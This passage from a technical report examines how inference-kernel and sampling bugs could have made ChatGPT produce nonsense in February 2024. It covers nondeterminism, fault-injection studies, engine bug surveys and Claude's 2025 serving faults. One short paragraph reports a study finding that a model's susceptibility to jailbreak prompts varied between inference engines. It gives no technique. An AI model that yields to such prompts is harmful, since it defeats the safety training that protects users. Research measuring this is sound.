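The ends of the stretches are running totals, or cumulative sums. A GPU adds the 200,000 probabilities in groups and then combines the groups. Because each addition rounds, a different grouping gives slightly different totals. Park and colleagues warn that this can make the results unstable across hardware configurations. Sometimes a running total goes down from one token to the next, which could not happen in exact arithmetic. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, this made it hard for the drawing code to identify items with zero probability,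 according to the description of a repair, PyTorch's *multinomial*. The tokens with zero probability are the ones that the filter has just removed, so a fault of this type could bring them back.

Another PyTorch user found what looks like a literal case of slightly wrong numbers. *Torch.multinomial with generator is not determinstic under certain conditions* reports a test in which the user made 1,000 draws from a million items and repeated them all 1,000 times with the same seed. Eleven of the draws did not always give the same item, and the alternatives were always exactly one position apart, such as 197,680 and 197,681.

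Even so, this is an unlikely cause of ChatGPT's nonsense. The slip probably happens when the random number falls almost exactly on the border between two stretches. A million items create many such borders, but a language model usually gives a handful of tokens nearly all the probability, so the random number would seldom land close enough to a border for rounding to matter.

Other mistakes in drawing tokens would either go unnoticed or leave a recognizable pattern. FlashInfer, a library of sampling kernels, once used the first request's seed for every request in a batch, even when the caller supplied separate seeds. Each reply on its own would still follow the model's probabilities, so no reader could have noticed. If the running total of probabilities reached only 0.97 instead of 1, 3% of the random numbers would exceed it. Code that then returned the last token in the vocabulary would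 insert the same piece of text every 30 tokens or so, a pattern that appears in no transcript.

The loops could also come from a random-number bug, but they are weak evidence for one because models also fall into loops when their random numbers are fine. In engines that add a random number to each logit, a bug that restarted the random generator before every step would give each token in the vocabulary the same number every time. Tokens with high numbers would always be favored, so a phrase that had appeared once would be likely to appear again. The dozen repetitions of "Happy listening!" would fit this pattern, as would the repeated "— and it is".

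The most plausible bad draw is one that adds too much randomness. In the method with random additions, doubling their size is mathematically the same as doubling the temperature. Unlike halved logits, though, extra randomness added after the filter has run can only reshuffle the tokens that passed it. Roush and colleagues tested this order and found that with several stricter filters, quality hardly fell even at a temperature of 3. With top-p, quality recovered only in part, because top-p keeps many tokens where the model is unsure. The average across all steps was 73 tokens at a temperature of 1. Such a fault would therefore leave predictable words alone and mostly affect places where many words could follow, which could produce the nearly grammatical rambling that users saw.

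### Shifted token numbers

A constant shift, with every token number off by one, would garble a reply from its first word. "The soup was too hot" might come out as five fragments unrelated to soup or to each other. The curtain answer begins with about 120 sensible words, which rules out a constant shift in that case.

A shift could also affect only some tokens. If the vocabulary were split across several GPUs, a wrong offset for the third GPU would corrupt only that GPU's tokens. But every reply long enough to need several of those tokens would contain unrelated fragments in the middle of good sentences, and those fragments would fit the grammar only by chance. A shift therefore doesn't explain well why nouns in the transcripts mostly appear where nouns belong.

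### How one wrong token leads to more

A fault that affects few tokens can still affect many replies. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 95% of 300-token replies, which are only a few paragraphs long, contain at least one error, because the chance of no errors is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If the chance per token is 0.1%, about 26% of such replies contain an error.

Critics of language models have used the same arithmetic to argue that long outputs must fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this arithmetic treats every token as equally risky and every error as final. Most tokens are nearly determined by grammar and context, and a much smaller number set the direction of the text. Models also correct themselves as they write. The 95% is therefore the share of replies with an error somewhere, and the share that turns into nonsense could be far smaller.

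The wrong token becomes part of the input for every later step, with nothing to mark it as a mistake. After "The soup was too seven", the model has to continue a sentence that hardly ever occurs in its training data. It may continue as if the word were a slip and go on about soup, or as if the sentence came from a text where "too seven" makes sense, such as experimental poetry. In the second case, the next word is likely to be odd as well.

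Researchers have planted errors in models' reasoning to see whether the models recover. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), a model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a math problem. Another model then inserted a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued as though it had written the mistake itself. Models could often recover and reach the right answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports similar experiments in which the model corrected the planted error unprompted in 27% of the continuations. In others it ignored the error and still got the answer right. When it got the answer wrong, it was more likely to have reused words from the planted text.

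Those models had to recover from only one error, and their software worked correctly afterwards. A faulty copy of ChatGPT would have kept producing new errors before the model had recovered from the old ones. At a rate of 1%, errors come about 100 tokens apart, which leaves room to recover, but at 20% they come about five tokens apart, so the model seldom completes a sentence before the next error. Strange text probably also makes the model spread its probability over more tokens, which gives a faulty filter or draw more chances to cause errors. Roush and colleagues describe long-text failure similarly, as small sampling errors that accumulate until the model can't recover.

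The curtain answer opens with 120 sensible words, or about 160 tokens, which allows a rough estimate of the error rate. If each token had a 1% chance of a visible error, 160 tokens would contain none 20% of the time. With a 5% chance, that would happen about once in 3,700 replies. The rate of visible errors was therefore probably low at the beginning, but by the fifth paragraph almost every phrase was wrong. Either earlier errors caused later ones or the fault itself grew worse as the reply went on. This is only one transcript, though other users described the same pattern.

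The next reply in the same conversation offers a clue about which it was. It opened in fairly plausible English, although all the earlier nonsense was now part of its input, so bad context alone was evidently not enough to produce nonsense at once. One explanation is that replies tend to open with stock phrases, which are hard to disrupt. Another is that errors built up in stored results. While it writes, an engine normally stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. For a new message, it may process the whole conversation afresh, with different kernels. If the kernels for writing stored slightly wrong results, the damage would build up over a reply and vanish at the start of the next. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* notes that corrupted stored results and numerical faults tend to persist, unlike stray tokens.

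That would be a case of wrong logits, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the bug was in the step where the model chooses tokens. But it fits the rise and fall of the text better than a filter that fails at random.

The nonsense could also start without bad text already in the context. The forum user cleared the old text by opening a new conversation but soon got nonsense there too, so the fault must have occurred again.

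### Why a kernel can work on one set of GPUs and fail on another

All the remaining candidates can give right results in one GPU configuration and wrong ones in another. Softmax, for example, divides each exponential by the total over the whole vocabulary. If "hot" and "salty" are on GPU A and "thin" and "seven" are on GPU B, the exponentials add up to 203.0 on A and 8.4 on B, and the GPUs must exchange these sums to get the full total of 211.4. If the code leaves out the exchange, each GPU divides by its own total, and the software then gives the two halves equal weight.

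| Token | GPU | Correct probability | Probability with separate totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | A | 70% | 37% |
| salty | A | 26% | 13% |
| thin | B | 3.5% | 44% |
| seven | B | 0.5% | 6% |

"Thin" is now the most likely word, and "seven" is about 13 times as likely as it should be. The same code gives the right answer on a single GPU, because that GPU's total is the full total. With eight GPUs, seven slices might contain no suitable token, yet each would get an eighth of the probability.

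Timing can also depend on the number of GPUs. In the design by Ruiz and colleagues, each GPU sends only a short summary of its slice while the multiplication is still running, so communication adds almost no time. Such software must wait for every summary before comparing them. If it compared them too early on one arrangement of chips, it could miss the GPU that held the best token, with the same result as if a filter had dropped that token.

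Kernels often switch methods to suit the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* mentions a method that splits a long sum into several shorter ones, which helps only at some batch sizes. User settings can also change the code path. vLLM's *topk topp sampler* uses one routine to draw a token if it doesn't need to sort the tokens and may use another if it does. A bug in one branch has no effect until a request takes that branch. The batch around a reply changes as other users' requests start and finish, so a reply could begin on a sound branch and continue on a faulty one, which would be another way for an answer to start well and then go wrong.

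Changing the number format can break a filter that worked before. Take top-k with *k* = 2 and logits of 5, 4.01, 4.00 and 2. A cut-off of 4.005 leaves exactly two tokens. In a coarser format, 4.01 and 4.00 may both become 4. Any cut-off then keeps both or removes both, so code that searches for a cut-off with exactly two tokens above it will never find one. Park and colleagues had to handle such ties explicitly in their kernel, which counts the equal logits, keeps as many as needed and stops the search after at most 18 rounds.

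Whether a memory bug appears can depend on whether a list has an even or odd length. PyTorch's *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior* describes code that read 32-bit numbers from memory laid out for 16-bit ones. A 32-bit number has to start at an address divisible by four, and the next address after a list of two-byte values meets that requirement only if the list has an even length, so the draw failed for lists of odd length. A vocabulary of 100,002 tokens would work on one GPU but fail when split across two, because each half would have 50,001 tokens. That bug probably stopped the program with an error, whereas OpenAI's did not, but a silent bug could depend on memory layout in the same way.

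### Which explanations remain

A constant shift of token numbers cannot explain the text, and ordinary rounding in the last step is very unlikely to. Three explanations remain: a filter that sometimes drops good tokens, sampling that was too random, and logits that became wrong when GPUs combined or stored their results.

A broken filter fits best overall, because it accounts for odd synonyms, invented words and switches of language in text that stays almost grammatical, and it belongs to the step that OpenAI named. Too much randomness in the draw belongs to that step too, but it explains the invented words less well, because a working filter would still leave "pedia" as the only choice. Wrong logits best explain why answers started well and then decayed, and the phrase "inference kernels" is broad enough to include them. None of these judgments is strong, because they rest on a few transcripts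 that users picked for their strangeness.

OpenAI could settle the matter by naming the kernel. Failing that, records from a single bad reply would be enough, if it kept them.

| Record | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| Logits at the earliest wrong token, next to those from a reference implementation | A large difference means wrong logits. If they match, the fault came later. |
| Tokens left after the filter | A missing top token, or thousands of extra ones, means a faulty filter. |
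| Random numbers used for the draw | With these, engineers can repeat the draw and see whether correct code picks the same token. |
| Token numbers chosen, next to the text shown | A mismatch means a shift. |
| Replies at temperature zero from the same machines | The software takes the top token and makes no draw, so nonsense here would clear the draw. |

A slower, more precise reference implementation never produces exactly the same logits as an optimized one, so some difference between them is expected. Gu and colleagues run the reference twice, in low and in full precision, to measure how much error rounding alone produces. If the optimized engine is much further than that from the full-precision result, the cause is a bug. The number of GPUs in the faulty configurations would also help locate the fault. If the nonsense came only from machines that split the vocabulary across GPUs, the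 exchange between GPUs would be the most likely cause, but if it also came from copies on a single GPU, that exchange could not be the cause.

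## Experiments that change the serving software and keep the weights fixed

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the ChatGPT of February 2024, but anyone can run the same open-weight model in different software and compare the replies. Researchers who did this in 2025 and 2026 saw three sizes of effect. Kernels that work correctly routinely produce replies that are worded differently but equally good. An unsuitable default setting is enough to make replies correct less often. Replies became incoherent only when researchers used an extreme setting, such as the high temperatures that Roush and colleagues tried, or corrupted numbers on purpose.

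### Why the order of addition matters

The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result, because the chip rounds after each step. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In the 16-bit format bf16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, so anything in between rounds to whichever of the two is closer, and the halfway point is about 1.0039. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. Both results are slightly off from the exact answer of 1.0043, but neither order is a bug.

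A language model does many such additions. Each logit in gpt-oss-120b, for example, is a sum of 2,880 products. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels split such sums into different groups at different batch sizes. The number and type of GPUs can also change the grouping. Many kernels keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller than in this example but doesn't remove them.

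Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how large the errors are when they reach the logits. They ran 500 questions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, first one at a time and then in batches of 50. The largest change in any logit averaged 0.28. Rounding moved a logit by at most 0.0625 in the soup example, so the errors had evidently grown through the layers. The most likely next token changed for 1.0% of the questions. Replacing a fused attention kernel with a textbook version of the same calculation had a bigger effect. The largest change then averaged 2.08, and the top token changed for 8.0% of the questions. In a 32-bit format the two versions agreed to within 0.0001, which confirms that they compute the same thing.

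A change of 0.28 can alter the top token only if the top two are nearly tied. At worst, the leader loses 0.28 and the runner-up gains 0.28, so the runner-up can't overcome a lead above 0.56. In the soup example, "hot" leads "salty" by a full point. Yuan and colleagues recorded a real near-tie. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Software that always takes the top token, a method called greedy decoding, would write "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The model would then continue from different text in each run, so the two replies can become very different even if no other near-tie occurs.

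Chatbots usually sample, so they could have picked either word anyway. For them, the size of the change in probabilities matters, and Wu and Xu prove a limit on it. If no logit moves by more than 0.28, no token's probability at temperature 1 can rise by a factor of more than about 1.75. In the soup example, the chance of "seven" could rise from 0.47% to about 0.83% at most. Such a change in batch size would leave sampled text about as sensible as before.

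### Different replies from the same weights

The best-known test of batch effects appears in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines. Horace He and colleagues sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight placed it in "New York City", both of which are correct.

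Horace He's team then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. A kernel that gets the same batch twice usually returns the same result, so the variation came from the changing batches. Willison (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that changing batch sizes are the main reason nearly all services give varying answers even without random sampling. If nearly all services vary this way and their users don't see gibberish, ordinary batch effects can't by themselves explain ChatGPT's nonsense.

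Occasionally the new wording changes the substance. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to label each of 70 prompts, and only the server's batch-invariant mode was changed. With the mode on, all 350 replies matched those from a run that handled one request at a time. With it off, the full reply varied with the server's other work on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied on 5 (7%).

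Operators seldom turn on deterministic modes because they slow the service down. In the medical device test, the run took 18% longer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the deterministic modes of two popular engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The paper's own system, which keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes only the values that would make the engine switch between them, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

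### When accuracy changes

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences affect scores. They ran four models with 7 to 8 billion weights in 12 setups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. All runs used greedy decoding, so each model would get the same score in all 12 setups if the setup made no difference. The table gives the standard deviation of the 12 scores, in percentage points, for two of the models on two sets of math problems.

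| Model | Problems | bf16 | float16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, so its replies contain more near-ties. In bf16, the length of its reply to the same AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Its replies diverged at some point on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems in bf16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. Its token probabilities also tended to vary more on four GPUs than on two.

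AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three of them. The figure measures the spread in scores, and a new setup could raise the score as easily as lower it. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem and averaged the results, the spread across six setups was only 0.37 points in bf16. It was 0.74 in the 32-bit format, where the setup should hardly matter, so the remaining spread was probably due to random sampling. These experiments show that hardware and batch size can change which problems a model gets right, but not that one setup makes it worse at math.

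In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that changing the inference engine can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. They ran five models in five engines and a reference implementation, keeping each model's weights and the type of GPU the same and using greedy decoding with one request at a time. On a set of grade-school math problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% in the reference implementation and 61.9% in the engine Ollama.

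Most of this gap came from two things Ollama did, not from rounding. It added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and removing that token raised the score by 7.35 points. It also applied a default repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens that have recently appeared, and turning that off raised the score by 11.67 points. Such a penalty typically divides a positive logit by 1.1, so a repeated token's logit drops from 20 to 18.2, and its odds against a token that hasn't appeared fall to about a sixth of what they were. This can prevent loops in a story, but solving a math problem requires repeating the same numbers.

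The penalty is especially relevant to ChatGPT because it acts between the logits and the choice of token, which is roughly where OpenAI said its bug was. A modest change there lowered a model's score by more than a tenth, even though its weights and logits were fine and the code worked as intended. If OpenAI's faulty kernels distorted some answers only mildly, those answers could have been wrong more often without looking strange.

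After Pape and colleagues accounted for the default settings, numerical differences still changed some scores, but in no consistent direction. In the engine LMDeploy, they found a top-k kernel that broke exact ties arbitrarily, depending on which thread finished first. Making the kernel break ties the same way every time lowered one model's score on 198 science questions by 3.54 points, or seven questions, so the arbitrary choices had happened to help.

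Besides measuring accuracy, Pape and colleagues tried prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to these prompts also differed between engines, by 8.9 percentage points. The results of testing a model's refusals in one engine may therefore not hold in another.

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, so it changes the weights themselves, but it is still a useful comparison for scale. When Wu and Xu rounded most of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's weights to an 8-bit format, the largest change in a logit was about 1, several times the effect of batch size. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a similar model with the 16-bit original and found only slightly lower accuracy. A model can evidently tolerate errors in all its weights at once, as long as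 each error is small.

### Faults injected on purpose

Researchers flip bits in a model's numbers while it runs to find out what larger errors do. They mostly want to know how cosmic rays and unreliable chips affect models, but a wrong number has the same effect on the text whatever caused it. The most relevant tests corrupt the result of a calculation and leave the weights unchanged.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit in one intermediate result per run, in three models and on 13 sets of tasks. The average drop in accuracy was small. A fault at the first token of the reply lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5% on yes-or-no questions and from 42.4% to 38.5% on programming tasks. Faults at later tokens usually did less damage, but not always. In one math problem, faults at most of the tested positions had almost no effect, but faults at two tokens cut accuracy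 by up to 10%. They suggest that these tokens affect the course of the reasoning, as a number in a calculation does.

In the runs with faults, Huang and colleagues also saw a DeepSeek model sometimes switch from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training data. The switch resembles ChatGPT's unrequested Spanglish, and it happened with greedy decoding, so a language switch can happen without random sampling.

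Errors near the end of the calculation often did the most harm. Huang and colleagues found that the early and middle layers often corrected a fault, while faults in the last three or four layers had fewer remaining steps to correct them. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, found no consistent trend across the layers of six small models, and in one of them the first layer was the most vulnerable. But in all six, the most vulnerable component was the final matrix, which produces the logits. In one model, an error in that matrix's output changed the reply more than 18% of the time, compared with generally 3% to 6% for errors in attention and feed-forward steps. The step that picks the token comes after all the layers, so none of them can correct its mistake before the token joins the text.

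Chai and colleagues injected faults into individual GPU instructions, so they could also see crashes. A single fault crashed the program or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%, mostly because more runs crashed. Among 200 silent errors, which change the output without a crash, as OpenAI's fault did, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong memory addresses. In one of the address errors, the GPU calculated the right value but stored it in the wrong place, which a programming mistake could also cause.

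Only some silent errors produce gibberish. Sun and colleagues, who injected more than 13 million faults in all, sorted wrong answers to math problems into subtly wrong ones and distorted ones, which had repeated or meaningless tokens. A fault in a single calculation distorted about 1% of outputs, compared with 13.28% for a fault in a stored weight. This is partly because a corrupted weight affects every token the model writes, while the faulty calculation happened only once. A kernel with a bug also runs for every token, so the 1% figure probably understates how often it would distort text.

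The size of the error mattered even more. In a 16-bit number, some bits set the order of magnitude and others set the finer digits. Flipping the top magnitude bit in the bf16 format can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Sun and colleagues traced nearly all distorted outputs to the highest bits, and none to errors confined to the finer digits. This is good evidence that rounding alone doesn't cause incoherence, although the experiments disturbed only one number at a time and rounding affects every number slightly.

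*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the symptoms change as errors become more frequent. The researchers flipped bits in the weights after loading them, so their test doesn't keep the weights fixed, but it covers a wider range of severity than the other experiments. On math problems, the lowest error rates mostly produced fluent answers with broken logic. At intermediate rates, some answers mixed English and Chinese and others stopped early. At high rates, the output was mostly malformed and repeated tokens.

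On programming tasks, the type of error changed abruptly as more bits were flipped. At rates up to one bit in a billion, or about 110 bits in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, most of the bad answers had faulty logic. At higher rates, all of them were malformed. ChatGPT's transcripts contain fluent drift, mixed languages and repeated phrases, so the errors may have been more severe in some conversations that evening than in others.

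### What these tests can't show about ChatGPT in 2024

These experiments show that changing the serving stack is enough to alter wording, accuracy and, if the errors are large, coherence. They provide much less evidence about which error OpenAI made. Most of them used greedy decoding, which makes replies easier to compare but skips the top-p filter and the random draw. OpenAI placed its bug at the step where the model chooses a token, so the tests mostly bypass the suspected code. Pape and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and found that the differences between engines persisted, but they were comparing whole engines, not testing for faults in the random draw.

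The injected faults also differ from a software bug, because a random bit flip changes one number and may never recur, while a bug causes the same error whenever the conditions are right. A bug might affect every token slightly or only those processed on one GPU, and none of the fault rates in these studies can represent either pattern.

Most of the test models had between 1 and 30 billion weights. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the models ChatGPT used in early 2024, but Morikawa's figure of hundreds of billions suggests they were much larger. Sun and colleagues found no clear relation between size and resilience among five Qwen2.5 models, but the largest had 32 billion weights. Pape and colleagues also note that their setup leaves out the heavy traffic, changing hardware and hidden routing of a commercial service. Without OpenAI's kernels and GPU configurations, no laboratory can estimate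 how many ChatGPT users got bad answers.

Researchers could run a closer test with fairly little compute by taking an open-weight model, leaving its logits unchanged and making the filter sometimes drop the top token. They could then repeat the test with the other candidate faults and compare the results with ChatGPT's transcripts. If only one fault produced replies that began well and then decayed into nearly grammatical nonsense, it would become the leading explanation, though proof would still require OpenAI's records.

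## Similar faults in open-source engines and other chatbots

OpenAI has kept its records of the incident private, but the developers of open-source engines discuss and fix their bugs in public, mostly on the code-hosting site GitHub. Two research teams have sorted hundreds of those bugs by symptom and cause. Some AI companies have also explained faults in their chatbots in more detail than OpenAI did in 2024. Some of the faults in these public accounts closely match the candidate explanations for ChatGPT's nonsense. Many others produced no nonsense and usually took much longer to find.

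### Two surveys of recorded bugs

Liu and colleagues studied bug reports from five engines: vLLM, llama.cpp, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. They started with about 2,500 reports that developers had closed by 1 December 2024, drew a random sample from each engine, and removed the ones that weren't bugs, which left 929. Two of the researchers read each report, its discussion and the fix, and labeled the bug's symptom and cause. This work took more than 500 hours.

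Crashes made up 65% of the bugs. Another 13% gave unexpected output, including 102 bugs where the text itself was wrong.

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Incoherent or meaningless text | 20 |
| Different replies although all randomness was off | 17 |
| Far too short, or never ending | 15 |
| Repetition | 13 |

ChatGPT's transcripts fit the rows for incoherent text and repetition. They don't fit the largest row, because they contain almost no garbled characters.

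A user can spot every fault in this table without knowing the correct answer. A fluent reply with a wrong number would be counted only if somebody had compared it with a reply from other software. Liu and colleagues put just 12 bugs in a category called "silent error", which they use for hidden defects, such as a conversion tool that turns one broken model file into another without warning. Most of the 102 bugs were silent in the more usual sense.

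Of the 145 causes that Liu and colleagues assigned to unexpected output, 88 were coding mistakes in the engine's own functions, 26 were configuration problems, and 15 were incompatible chips or software versions. Two bugs elsewhere in the survey are close to the step that OpenAI blamed. In llama.cpp, one sampling method kept a running value that simultaneous requests had to share, so they interfered with each other. In vLLM, the random-number generators on GPUs that held different stages of a model got out of sync. A developer testing one request at a time on a single GPU could easily have missed both bugs, because neither would matter in that setup.

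Gu and colleagues looked only for silent errors. They searched the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, another popular engine, for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage". They found 90 bugs and studied the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was lower accuracy on standard tests, where the replies look normal but more of them are wrong. The other bugs caused nonsense, loops, inconsistent replies or output that other programs couldn't read.

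The causes came from all over the software:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Framework code, which coordinates requests and runs the engine | 30.6% |
| Model code, which defines the layers and settings of a particular model | 25.5% |
| Kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

These percentages fit a total of 98 labels better than a total of 70, so some bugs probably had more than one cause. Kernels, which OpenAI blamed in 2024, account for about a quarter. A drop in accuracy could come from any of the four causes, so developers had little idea where to look from the symptom alone. In more than 60% of cases they switched settings on and off until the problem disappeared, or wrote a small program that reproduced it.

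Several of the bugs appeared only in some GPU configurations. Gu and colleagues reproduced 17 bugs, at least four of which occurred when the operator split a model across GPUs. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave garbled output on two GPUs because one piece of code passed the wrong arguments to the feed-forward layers. In another arrangement of the same model, the second GPU never loaded the final matrix, although the stored weights were fine. Gu and colleagues had to leave out seven more bugs because they needed particular hardware, either Nvidia's Blackwell generation or chips that use AMD's software. OpenAI's phrase about incorrect results in "certain GPU configurations" therefore describes an ordinary kind of bug.

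Neither set of counts measures how often such faults occur, because a bug enters the surveys only if a user notices and reports it and a developer then closes the report. Crashes are obvious, but if a model becomes two points worse at math, somebody has to run a test, distrust the result and rule out other explanations before reporting it. Both surveys therefore probably undercount faults that degrade a model's output without crashing it. Gu and colleagues' search terms also shaped their sample, since a search for "accuracy" will turn up accuracy bugs. Bugs in companies' private kernels are missing too, because those kernels aren't on GitHub. The mix of bugs inside a company like OpenAI could be quite different, since it controls its own machines and can test on them, while volunteers run vLLM on many kinds of hardware.

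### Tracing a silent error to its source

The bug that made Gemma 3 add up a sandwich order wrongly shows that a fault can go unexplained for months even when anyone can read the code. Some of Gemma 3's layers let each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, called a sliding window, while others can use the whole text. vLLM applied the window to every layer. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to a short passage, fell by nearly 30% under vLLM. vLLM gave no error or warning, and its developers spent those months on wrong explanations.

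A developer who suspects such a fault can run the same model in a trusted reference implementation and compare the intermediate results. This is tedious because the two programs divide up the work differently. For example, the engine may calculate attention with one large multiplication where the reference uses three. Gu and colleagues built Ekka, a system that uses a language model for the tedious part.

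Ekka first matches each component of the engine with its counterpart in the reference. It then writes and runs short programs that rearrange the numbers from each pair so that they line up. To tell a bug from rounding, it calculates an error ratio for each pair:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $X_T$ is the engine's result, $X_R$ is the reference's result in the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the reference's result in full precision. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction divides the engine's total error by the error from rounding alone.

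For a list with a single number, if the full-precision result is 10.00 and the low-precision reference gives 10.04, rounding accounts for an error of 0.04. An engine that gives 9.95 has an error of 0.05 and a ratio of 1.25. An engine that gives 10.40 has an error of 0.40 and a ratio of 10.

Ekka flags ratios above 1.5 as suspicious. In tests on models that worked correctly, 99% of components had ratios below 1.41, while in nine reproduced bugs the faulty component had a ratio between 3.13 and about 1,094. Every component after a faulty one also receives wrong numbers, so Ekka looks for the earliest point after which the ratio stays high. It ignores single spikes, which usually mean it has lined up the numbers badly.

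On the 17 reproduced bugs, the faulty component was among the three suspects Ekka named in a single attempt 80% of the time. With five attempts, the success rate was 88%. A diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four open bugs, and the developers confirmed all four. In one, vLLM had left out the start-of-text token for Gemma 3, which made the model worse at math. Pape and colleagues saw another model lose accuracy because Ollama added an extra start-of-text token.

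The ratios don't predict how strange the text will look. SGLang's own sliding-window bug gave Gemma 3 a window of the wrong size, and the model produced garbage. The error ratio was 3.13, the lowest of the nine. The vLLM bug had a ratio of 17, yet the model still wrote well-formed sentences but got sums wrong. The ratio measures the error at the faulty component, and later layers can shrink or magnify it.

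Ekka might not have found OpenAI's bug. Gu and colleagues designed it for the layers and their kernels, and it skips components that exist in only one of the two programs, such as SGLang's code for processing logits. If ChatGPT's logits were right and the software picked tokens from them badly, every ratio would have been close to 1, which would still have usefully ruled out the layers as the cause. Ekka is also poorly suited to bugs that depend on several requests arriving together, since they may not recur when an engineer repeats the test.

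### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic had three serving faults at once in August and September 2025. Its account, published on 17 September, gave dates, the affected models, fragments of code and, for one fault, the share of requests affected. Anthropic also denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand, which outsiders can't check, but it gave specific causes for the faults and fixed them.

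From 5 August, some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were sent by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could take inputs of a million tokens, and they got worse answers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

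The share of users affected was much higher, because a small error rate adds up over many requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. But Claude's routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

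Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers handled short requests badly or say whether they ran exactly the same weights. The misrouting is therefore weaker evidence than the other two faults about what software can do to a fixed model.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. An answer to a question in English might have the Thai word for "hello" in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

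Of the documented incidents, Claude's has the cause most like the one OpenAI gave. An optimization went wrong during token generation on some of Anthropic's hardware, and users saw words that didn't belong. But Claude's replies seem to have continued normally after the stray word, as ZAYA1-8B's did, while ChatGPT's became incoherent. Rare errors in the probabilities evidently do little harm to the rest of a reply.

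In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude occasionally dropped its most likely token when running on TPUs at temperature zero. Claude computes probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps to a 32-bit format that the chip handles natively. The most likely token can differ between the two formats. In the soup example, "hot" has a probability of 0.7021 in 32 bits and 0.7031 after rounding to bf16. If the maximum probability comes from one format and the probability of "hot" from the other, a check that the two are equal fails. The engineers added a workaround.

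In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic released new sampling code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround, which it believed it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a second bug. Claude used an approximate version of top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but can make mistakes among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

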